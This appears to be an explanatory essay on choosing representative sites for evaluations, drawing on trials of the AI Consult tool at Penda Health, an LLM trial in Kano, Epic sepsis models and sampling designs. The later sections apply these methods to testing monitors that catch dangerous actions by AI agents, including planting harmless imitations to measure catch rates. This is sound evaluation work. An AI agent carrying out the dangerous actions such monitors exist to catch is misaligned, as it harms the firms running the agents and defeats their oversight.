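AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Whenever an officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow comes with advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

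Penda is a well-studied site. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that it introduced electronic records in 2017 and added automatic reminders for common conditions in 2019 and 2020. Within a year of the reminders and other improvements, adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. Penda introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024, but clinicians had to ask for its advice and used it in only about 60% of visits. Ten of the paper's 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI, which also paid for the study.

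From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to look for errors in the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits). These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, so even Penda had plenty of room to improve.

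The clinicians had a lot of help by then. Penda had appointed an experienced user at each clinic to encourage the others, coached clinicians individually and told them how their handling of red alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the first month, when they had received training but none of this follow-up, most of the results were weaker:

| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction from March (95% interval) |
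|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The software also checked the notes of clinicians without the tool, but didn't show them the results. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so having the tool made little difference. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were. After the coaching began, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

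A clinic that installed AI Consult without coaching its staff might get something like the first month's results. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because Penda also sped up the software and adjusted the alert thresholds during the first month, and the clinicians gained practice. The intervals also overlap, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

An infant with a fever and low oxygen died during that first month, after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, so Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw them. In a benchmark of the model alone, those alerts would have counted as a success.

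### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, reports a second trial at Penda, which measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and research assistants telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged which cases were failures, without knowing who had used the tool.

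Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between facilities and between clinical officers, the odds were lower with the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool.

Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

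| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The combined failure rate is higher with the tool only because more of the tool's patients went to clinic B, where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

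The real groups were also spread unevenly across facilities. Zimmerman saw 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the comparison group, while Pipeline saw 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause. Differences between individual clinicians may have contributed, since the adjustment also keeps a few busy clinicians from dominating the result.

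The adjusted ratio is the better guide, but it is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That is the adjusted estimate, and a reader could easily miss that the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers estimated that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

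Both studies took place at Penda, so the choice of provider can't explain why their results differ. The main difference is what they measured. In the second trial, the family doctors who judged the notes from 2,000 visits also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. The first study found no significant difference in how patients felt about a week later, when 3.8% of those who answered in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it.

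The second trial also shows that clinicians may not fully follow an alert even when its advice is sound. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28%.

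### Would the tool help more at less prepared clinics?

The two research teams give reasons to expect opposite results at other clinics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's regular audits and performance feedback left less for the tool to improve, so clinics with fewer resources might benefit more. Korom and colleagues call Penda a particularly strong setting for digital tools and stress how much work it took to get clinicians to use this one. Neither study tested whether the room for improvement or the difficulty of getting clinicians to use the tool would matter more at a less prepared clinic.

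Differences among Penda's own clinics are little help in predicting how the tool would work elsewhere. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, and its effect appeared to vary little between clinics. But the data were also compatible with much larger variation. At the upper end of the interval for that variation, a clinic one standard deviation worse than average would have nearly twice the average odds ratio, enough to turn a benefit into a harm. All 16 clinics also share a records system and a quality programme, so even identical results across them would not show what happens at a clinic that has neither.

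A tool's effect at a site may also change as staff get used to it. In the first study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests that these clinicians had learned to avoid some errors. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could instead erode skills. They cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which examined this risk in doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

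Either change would affect a later trial. Suppose staff catch 70% of problems unaided and 80% with a tool, a gain of 10 points. If a year's reliance on the tool lowers their unaided rate to 60%, researchers who then withdraw it from half the staff will measure a gain of 20 points, even though staff with the tool still catch 80%. If staff have instead learned from the tool and now catch 75% unaided, the measured gain will be only 5 points. Something like this may have happened at Penda, where the second trial began four days after the first study ended. If the researchers assigned clinicians to groups again, some clinicians in the comparison group had just spent weeks working with AI Consult.

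### A similar tool in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and afterwards judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

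The health workers liked the tool. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients, and in 95% of cases they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. The doctors who had examined the patients saw much less improvement. These doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but health workers also ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless. Laboratory results showed that the feedback led to fewer unnecessary tests for malaria and more for anaemia and urinary infections, without a significant increase in real cases detected.

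Academic doctors reviewed 59 cases using only the written records. The researchers had chosen these cases mainly because the clinic's doctors had seen a large potential for harm or a large change between plans. The academic doctors judged that the feedback had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients saw a reduction of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

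This matters for the Penda results because the doctors who found fewer errors there had also seen only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. But the academic doctors in Kano may have been right. They valued the extra treatment that the tool recommended for high blood pressure more highly, perhaps because they knew more about the condition's long-term risks.

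The weaker result in Kano can't be attributed to the site. The provider, EHA Clinics, had its own electronic records system, trained its staff in clinical protocols and employed one of the paper's authors, so it was fairly well prepared, as Penda was. The tool, the staff and the measures of success all differed from Penda's. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, which may have changed how carefully they weighed the advice.

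PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored the second Penda trial, is also running a trial among less well-equipped health workers. According to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, it is testing a telephone hotline in Nigeria that gives AI-generated answers to health workers without internet access. No results appear to have been published yet.

### Sepsis warnings in American hospitals

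Researchers have compared many more sites when studying software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because they can often check its predictions against existing hospital records. The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic health records. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

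Studies usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

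Site selection may be part of the explanation. An editorial published with the Michigan study, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, noted that the earlier results came from health systems that had presented them alongside Epic, and that a model's success in one setting may not carry over to another. But the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures could therefore reflect the change of hospital, the change of definition, or both.

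Later studies confirmed that results vary widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the average at 0.65 and attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to factors other than chance. The model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, including some of the hospitals that most needed it.

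The gap was smaller for another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will need to return to hospital. It averaged 0.70 in outside tests, compared with 0.73 at the one site for which Epic had reported a result. Even these averages may not describe American hospitals in general, because such a review includes only hospitals that could test the model and publish the result.

The figures for the sepsis model are also out of date. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. An Epic spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* pointed out that the studies in the review had mostly tested first-generation models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*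 (2026) tested the new version on about 227,000 hospital stays at four major health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That is much better, but the study still found large differences between institutions and many false alarms. The four health systems are also large, and a small hospital would have fewer patients to train the model on.

Some models perform well at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's sepsis model at four sites in a community health system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 and varied little between sites.

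None of these figures measures whether patients did better, and a model with the same AUROC at two hospitals may raise a much larger share of false alerts at one of them. Suppose it flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. At a hospital where 100 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it will raise 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so almost half are correct. Where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it will raise 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one in seven is correct. A monitor for AI agents would have the same problem at a firm whose agents rarely misbehave, and staff who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them.

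## How should sites be chosen for an evaluation?

Evaluators who want results that hold beyond well-studied sites have to plan for this before the first test. They need to name the target population, list its sites, decide which site characteristics might change the method's effect, choose the study sites, and record whom they approached and who refused.

### Naming the target and building a list

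The target population should depend on the decision the evaluation will inform. For the agent monitor, an insurer might want to know about the firms it covers, and a regulator about every firm in the country that runs agents. The evaluator also has to decide whether to average over firms or over tasks, since one large firm may run half of all the tasks.

The sampling frame turns the definition into a list of names. No single list is likely to cover every AI deployment, so evaluators would probably have to start from partial ones:

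| Possible frame | Whom it would cover | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's customer list | Firms that buy the method directly | Firms that buy through a reseller, and firms that might buy later |
| An AI developer's business accounts | Firms that pay that developer for access to its models | Users of other developers' models, and firms that run downloadable models on their own machines |
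| A national business register, with a survey to find AI users | Firms of every size, whichever products they use | Unregistered businesses, and firms whose staff use AI without telling their managers |
| Government registers of algorithms | Public bodies that report their systems | Private firms, and public bodies that don't report |

A customer list is cheap, but it supports conclusions only about customers. A business register covers the widest range of businesses but costs the most to use. In the British government's survey, only 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, so an evaluator who phoned businesses at random would need to complete more than three calls, on average, to find one that might have a deployment.

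Developers' account lists can omit businesses that get their agents through a software supplier. If a supplier builds agents for 500 dental practices under a single account, a lottery over accounts could select the supplier but none of the practices. Small operators without technical staff are especially likely to depend on such suppliers. Combining several lists would help, but a firm on two of them has two chances of selection unless the evaluator removes duplicates.

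If the gaps remain, the evaluator can narrow the claim. A test that draws sites from the vendor's direct customers supports a claim about those customers, and the report should name the groups that could not have been selected.

### Which characteristics to record

To choose sites well, an evaluator needs data on moderators, not just a name and address, for every eligible site, including those that will never host a test. All the methods for obtaining representative sites benefit from these data, according to *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022).

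Evidence from a very different field suggests collecting data on the characteristics of each site before data on the individuals within it. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, used census data to repeat one natural experiment in more than 100 combinations of country and year, estimating how having two children of the same sex affects whether a couple has a third child and whether the mother works. When they predicted the effect in a new place, characteristics of the country and year reduced the error more than characteristics of the individual women did. Dehejia and colleagues caution that they had few individual characteristics to work with, and that some of the national measures, such as the share of people in the labour force, were close to the outcomes.

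For an AI monitor, this would mean recording facts about the operator and its systems before facts about individual users. Earlier sections suggest recording who reads the alerts, what the agents have permission to do, how much of each session's record the monitor receives, how long the tasks run, and whether anyone has tuned the settings. A developer's usage data can show how experienced each user is but may include few of these facts, so the evaluator would have to ask the firms for them.

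The list of characteristics should also be short. Three yes-or-no characteristics already divide the frame into eight kinds of site, so an evaluator who can test only ten sites can include just one of most kinds.

### Random, stratified and purposive sampling

In simple random sampling, the evaluator draws sites at random, with every site in the frame having the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Purposive sampling is any deliberate choice of sites, whether made through personal contacts or by solving an optimisation problem.

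Olsen and Orr proposed stratified random sampling in 2016 as a way to reduce site selection bias in social experiments, borrowing it from survey research. Let W(h) be stratum h's share of the target population, ȳ(h) the average result at its study sites, S(h) the standard deviation between its sites, and n(h) the number of study sites in it. Then

estimate = Σ W(h) × ȳ(h)

variance of the estimate = Σ W(h)² × S(h)² / n(h)

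The weights W(h) allow the evaluator to study some strata more heavily than others without distorting the overall result.

The invented population of 100 deployments has two natural strata, with 20 well-studied sites that catch 90% of serious failures on average and 80 ordinary ones that catch 60%. So far, all sites of one kind have performed alike. Suppose instead that catch rates vary between sites, with a standard deviation of 5 points among the well-studied deployments and 15 among the ordinary ones, and that the evaluator can measure each site's rate exactly but can afford only ten sites. With five of each kind,

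estimate = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%

variance = 0.2² × 5² / 5 + 0.8² × 15² / 5 = 0.2 + 28.8 = 29

The standard error is the square root of 29, or about 5.4 points. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Ten study sites | Expected result | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All well-studied | 90% | 1.6 points | 24 points |
| Simple random sample of all 100 | 66% | 5.7 points | None |
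| Five well-studied and five ordinary, weighted | 66% | 5.4 points | None |
| Two well-studied and eight ordinary, weighted | 66% | 4.3 points | None |

These figures don't include the finite-population correction, which makes standard errors smaller when a sample includes a large part of the population. Choosing two sites from one stratum and eight from the other samples a tenth of each, so the correction would reduce the standard error from 4.3 to about 4.1.

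The test at ten well-studied sites has by far the smallest error bars, but its 95% interval would be about 87% to 93%, far above the true 66%. The interval for two well-studied sites and eight others would be roughly 58% to 74%. A reader who compared the two reports without knowing how the evaluators chose their sites would probably trust the less accurate one.

Almost all the uncertainty in the stratified estimate comes from the ordinary deployments, because there are more of them and they vary more. The variance is smallest when the number of sites in each stratum is proportional to W(h) × S(h), which here is 1 for the well-studied sites and 12 for the ordinary ones. One well-studied and nine ordinary sites would therefore give a slightly smaller standard error (4.1) than two and eight. But the variation among well-studied sites can't be estimated from only one of them, so two is a sensible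 minimum.

Evaluators won't know these standard deviations in advance. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the weights are right. Omitting the weights biases the estimate upward here, since the unweighted average over five sites of each kind is 75%, which is 9 points too high.

### Designs that compute the best sites

A lottery works less well when the budget covers only two or three sites, because the few it picks may be unusual. Several researchers have developed methods for calculating which sites would be most informative. These methods all depend on assumptions about how effects at different sites are related.

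Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, start from the decisions that the trials will inform. Their example is a training programme that helps migrant workers send money home by phone. A trial on the migration route from Gaibandha district to Dhaka, in Bangladesh, had found relatively large benefits. The funder would pay for trials on two more routes in each of Bangladesh, Pakistan and India, and the researchers had a list of 841 routes across the three countries to choose from.

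Their method works as follows:

1. Describe, as a probability distribution, what is likely to be true about the effect at every site, including how strongly the effects at different sites are related.
2. Pick a possible set of study sites and simulate the results that trials there might give.
3. After each simulated result, update the distribution and adopt the programme at every site where the expected effect is at least as large as the cost.
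4. Average the benefit over many simulations, repeat for other sets of sites, and choose the set with the highest average.

If T(s) is 1 where the programme goes ahead and 0 elsewhere, the benefit is

Σ T(s) × [effect(s) − cost(s)]

A trial is valuable if it changes decisions, so it does the most good at a site that resembles many others where the right decision is still in doubt. Gechter and colleagues based the starting distribution partly on how similar the routes were in distance and household income, and partly on an economic model of migrants' choices, fitted to the original trial. The chosen routes were mostly typical. The routes with the largest expected effects tended to be outliers, and the original trial's route was also an outlier.

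The choice of routes mattered much more in Bangladesh than in Pakistan or India. In Bangladesh, the worst pair of routes would deliver only about 13% of the benefit of the best pair. The best pair was only 8% better than the worst in Pakistan and 6% better in India, because the right decision was already fairly clear on many routes. Among the routes where it was not clear, the advantage rose to 41% in Pakistan and 33% in India.

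Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, require less prior knowledge. They assume only that the evaluator knows, for any two sites i and j, an upper limit C(i, j) on how far their effects can differ. Each target site will use the result from the study site with the smallest limit. The evaluator then chooses the k study sites that minimise

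Σ over target sites j of [the smallest C(i, j) among study sites i]

This is the k-median problem, which operations researchers use to place facilities close to clients. Suppose a monitor's target population consists of six software firms and four clinics. The monitor's effects can differ by up to 5 points between sites in the same trade and by up to 30 between sites in different trades. If both tests are at software firms, the maximum differences between each target site and the most similar test site add up to 6 × 5 + 4 × 30 = 150 points. With one test in each trade, they add up to 10 × 5 = 50. The evaluator should therefore test one software firm and one clinic, even if software firms are easier to recruit.

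Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, among all non-random designs, this choice minimises the worst possible loss from wrong decisions when effects may vary a lot. The method uses only the nearest study site because averaging in more distant ones would reduce noise but add bias, and bias matters more in the worst case. Its weak point for AI is that somebody has to supply the limits. The limits are also the same in both directions, so an evaluator who expects a monitor to do worse outside the study can't build that expectation into the basic version.

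Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling represents each site outside the study as a weighted average of sites in it. For example, a medium-sized firm might resemble an average of a large firm and a small one. Bouyamourn explains that the method's guarantee requires effects to change smoothly with the recorded characteristics. If a monitor fails abruptly once a firm has nobody on duty at night, averaging results from a firm with night staff and one without would poorly predict how the monitor performs at either kind of firm.

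Bouyamourn also assumes smooth effects, but his design is for evaluators who suspect that the frame is unrepresentative in a particular direction. For instance, a monitor's future customers may have fewer security staff than the firms on the list. The evaluator states the direction and the largest plausible difference. An algorithm then alternates between searching for the target population that the current study sites would represent worst and searching for the study sites that best cover all such populations found so far.

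He compared the designs using data from a class-size experiment in 75 Tennessee schools and a microcredit trial in 81 pairs of Moroccan villages. In some simulations, he made the target schools more disadvantaged than the candidate schools, or gave more weight to villages with less economic potential. The table gives the average size of the error, in test-score points for the schools and dirhams a year for the villages.

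| Design | Schools, no shift | Schools, shift of 2 SD | Villages, no shift | Villages, shift of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouyamourn's design | 0.40 | 2.21 | 82 | 1,660 |
| k-median | 0.37 | 6.95 | 84 | 3,611 |
| Synthetic purposive sampling | 1.91 | 4.79 | 244 | 3,771 |
| Stratified | 2.58 | 4.15 | 1,239 | 4,538 |
| Simple random | 1.63 | 7.30 | 1,332 | 3,716 |

Bouyamourn's design did best in both shifted populations, but he had given it the true direction of the shift. He calls this unrealistic and says the design still needs testing with a wrong direction. Even with the right direction, its error could be large. For a shift of one standard deviation, microcredit reduced the villages' average profits by 723 dirhams, and the design's error was 2,181 dirhams.

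Stratification did better than a simple lottery in only two of the four columns. Stratifying reliably helps only when the strata separate sites with different effects, as the two kinds of deployment do in the invented example.

### Is a calculated choice better than a lottery?

Gechter and colleagues report large losses from choosing sites at random. A trial on one random route brought almost no benefit, and with more routes the benefit was still well below the optimum. However, they paired random selection with a crude decision rule, under which the policymaker adopts the programme everywhere if the average effect exceeds the cost and nowhere otherwise, while their own design allowed a separate decision for each route. The loss therefore comes from both the rule and the random selection, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

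The rule a policymaker follows matters a great deal. When Gechter and colleagues chose the routes with the largest expected effects, a policymaker who allowed for how unusual those routes were still learned something useful, but one who followed the crude rule did net harm in Bangladesh with one or two study sites. Gechter and colleagues also scored every design using the same starting distribution they had used to choose their own sites, so their design was bound to score highest.

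Choosing sites at random worked better than a D-optimal design in a test that used the results of real trials. A D-optimal design is a standard technique that picks sites whose characteristics should best reveal a straight-line relationship with the effect. *AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmarks for experimental designs, tested both methods on data from seven microcredit trials in different countries. The task was to observe a few sites and then guess whether the effect at each of the others was positive or negative. Random choice led to more correct guesses, and its accuracy kept rising as sites were added, while accuracy under the D-optimal design levelled off.

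The likely reason is that the effects did not vary linearly with the recorded characteristics, though Wang and colleagues did not establish this. They found no general advantage for random choice either. When the task was to find the site with the largest effect, random choice often did best on the microcredit data, but adaptive methods, which use early results to choose the next site, beat it on data from an American health survey.

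These findings are compatible, because a calculated design does well if its assumptions are roughly right, and a lottery protects against wrong assumptions if it draws enough sites. Nobody yet has good data on how the effect of an AI monitor varies between firms, so a calculated design's assumptions would be mostly guesswork. A stratified lottery is the safer default with ten or more sites. With two or three, it makes more sense to choose a typical site from each of the largest strata and to say that the choice was a judgement.

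Adding sites on a fixed budget does not always help, because each one has set-up costs. In Gechter and colleagues' calculations, the benefit began to fall at five or six sites in Bangladesh and at three in Pakistan, as the number of households at each site shrank.

A very small pilot may even do best with only one kind of site. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, model a pilot that leads to a larger trial only if its result is statistically significant, with adoption depending on a second significant result. The expected benefit is

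E[Test₁ × Test₂ × effect in target population]

where each Test is 1 if the result is significant and 0 if not. In a tiny pilot, noise is the main obstacle to passing the first test. The best use of the money is then a single group, chosen because its expected effect is large, it predicts the target population well or it is cheap to recruit. As the budget grows, noise matters less and the mismatch with the target population matters more, until a representative sample is best.

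The result for tiny pilots also holds if adoption follows directly from the pilot, but Li and colleagues show that how well a group predicts the target should then matter more in choosing the group. Their model is about deciding whether to continue with a method, so it doesn't justify using a pilot at one kind of firm to tell an insurer how well a monitor performs at all firms.

### Rare and severe failures

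An average over sites can hide sites with low catch rates. In the invented population, the average catch rate is 66%. But if the rates at ordinary deployments follow a bell curve, about a quarter of those deployments, or 20 of the 100 sites, catch fewer than half of serious failures. A regulator may care more about the number of such sites than about the average.

The average is also misleading if dangerous actions are concentrated at a few sites. Suppose 1,000 firms use a monitor. At 950 of them, 5% of dangerous actions get through. At the other 50, agents have wide permissions, nobody reads the alerts promptly, and 60% get through. The average across firms is about 8%. But if 40% of all dangerous actions occur at those 50 firms, 27% of the total get through (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60%).

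A simple random sample of 20 firms would include one hard site on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none. The evaluator can instead draw ten firms from each group, which gives every hard site 19 times the chance of an ordinary one. The plain average over these 20 firms is 32.5%, which describes nothing of interest. To estimate the average over firms, each hard site should count for the 5 firms it represents and each ordinary site for 95:

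(10 × 5 × 60% + 10 × 95 × 5%) / 1,000 = 7.75%

To estimate the share of all dangerous actions that get through, the evaluator can give the two groups weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which again gives 27%. This second calculation also assumes that, within each group, firms with more dangerous actions don't let a larger share through. The evaluator can then use the same 20 tests to answer both questions, and can look for the causes of failure at ten hard sites.

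Oversampling hard sites requires a sampling frame that shows which sites are likely to be hard, and the evaluator may guess wrong, so every site should keep some chance of selection, including those that look safe. A clean result from a small random sample does not rule out a fairly common weakness. If none of 20 randomly chosen sites has a certain weakness, up to about 14% of all sites could still have it, at 95% confidence. To get that limit below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 randomly chosen sites, none with the weakness.

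Some failures are so rare that none will happen at any site during the test. Evaluators could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions at each site and count how many the monitor and the staff catch. They would still need incident records or larger samples of use to estimate how often real dangerous actions occur, because the test only measures how a site responds to planted ones.

### Recording refusals

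A lottery determines which organisations evaluators approach, but each organisation decides whether to take part. In American education, this results in an unrepresentative group of participants. *How Much Can External Validity Bias Be Reduced* (Bell, Olsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that the school districts in rigorous studies are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average.

Stratification doesn't correct for sites refusing to be tested, because willing and unwilling sites can differ within a stratum. Suppose half of the ordinary deployments would agree to a test and half would refuse, and operators catch 70% of serious failures at the willing sites and 50% at the unwilling ones. The evaluator will record 70% for the stratum instead of 60%. The overall estimate becomes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74%, which is 8 points too high even though the sites were drawn at random.

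When a site refuses, the evaluator should draw its replacement by lottery from the same stratum. Taking the easiest site to persuade would bring back the bias that the lottery was meant to prevent. Even a randomly drawn replacement will be a willing site, however. The evaluator could instead use balanced sampling, which means deliberately recruiting sites so that the sample resembles the population on recorded characteristics. *A Design-Based Approach to Improve External Validity in Welfare Policy Evaluations* (2016) describes this method as requiring no random sampling and allowing for high rates of refusal. Balanced sampling can't account for characteristics that nobody has recorded, such as how seriously managers take safety. Researchers funded by the US Institute of Education Sciences have compared ways of selecting sites and replacing those that refuse, and have developed tools for choosing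 between random and balanced sampling.

A useful record would have one line for every site approached, with:

- its stratum and the characteristics known from the frame
- who approached it, when, and how it answered
- the reason for any refusal, in the site's own words if possible
- any change that the site demanded, such as switching off automatic blocking
- whether it replaced another site, and whether it later dropped out

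This takes little effort and lets readers compare the firms that took part with those that didn't. Asking the firms that refuse two or three questions, such as how many people read security alerts, would make the comparison much more informative. Some may also accept a smaller request. For example, a firm that won't let a monitor interrupt its agents might let it keep a log for a month, which would at least show how often those agents do something dangerous.

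A vendor can avoid many refusals by building the test into the product, as happened with the energy letters. A monitor could start in logging mode at every new customer that consents, and the vendor could randomly choose the week each customer's alerts begin. Each firm would get the whole product within a month or two, and comparing firms with and without alerts in the same week would measure the alerts' effect. The vendor would need a plan for dangerous actions that the monitor logs before a firm's alerts are on, and the results would still cover only firms that had chosen to buy.

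## Can results from unrepresentative sites be corrected afterwards?

Evaluators can sometimes correct results from unrepresentative sites after a test is over. How well the correction works depends mainly on whether the test included at least a few sites of the kinds it under-represents.

### Reweighting

Reweighting gives more weight to results from the kinds of site that evaluators were unlikely to study. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) compares it to survey sampling, except that nobody knows the selection probabilities in advance, so the analyst has to estimate them. For sites, this requires the same recorded characteristics for the study sites and the target population. A logistic regression can then estimate each site's chance p of being studied from its characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on:

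log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each study site gets a weight of 1/p, which is roughly the number of sites in the target population that it stands for.

In the invented population of 100 deployments, evaluators could expect to study 8 well-studied sites (p = 0.40) and 2 ordinary ones (p = 0.025), and their plain average was 18 points too high. With weights of 2.5 and 40, the average becomes

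(8 × 2.5 × 90 + 2 × 40 × 60) / (8 × 2.5 + 2 × 40) = 66%

which is correct. If the question is only about the 90 deployments that nobody tested, the right weight is (1 − p)/p, the odds against being studied. The weights are then 1.5 and 39, and the answer is 64%.

The correction reduces precision, because two ordinary sites now get 80% of the weight. If catch rates vary between sites as much as in the earlier sampling example, the standard error is about 8.5 points, compared with 5.7 for a simple random sample of ten. Tipton (2021), in *The Generalizer*, gives a similar illustration for a trial in 40 schools, 12 of which should be rural. If the sample has only two rural schools and too few suburban ones, reweighting makes the standard error 64% larger than that of the uncorrected average. Reweighting is impossible if the sample has no rural schools.

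Reweighting depends on two conditions. First, among sites with the same recorded characteristics, those in the study must have the same average result as those outside it. This holds if the analyst has measured every moderator linked to selection. Second, every kind of site in the target population must have some chance of being studied, and in practice at least one site of each kind must appear in the data.

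Nobody can test the first condition with the study's own data. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) says that it is often a strong assumption and that people must use their knowledge of the subject to judge it. Refusals can easily make it false. In the earlier example where only the more capable ordinary firms agreed to a test, reweighting would leave the 8-point error unchanged. In the energy trials, correcting with household records similarly failed because of unmeasured differences between utilities.

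Evaluators sometimes measure a moderator at the study sites but not in the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2020) addresses this problem. An analyst can try a range of plausible values for the moderator in the target population. Suppose a monitor adds 30 points to the catch rate where someone is on call to read alerts and 10 points elsewhere, and 80% of the study sites have someone on call. The study finds an average gain of 26 points. If between 20% and 60% of all customers have someone on call, the average gain across customers is between 14 and 22 points.

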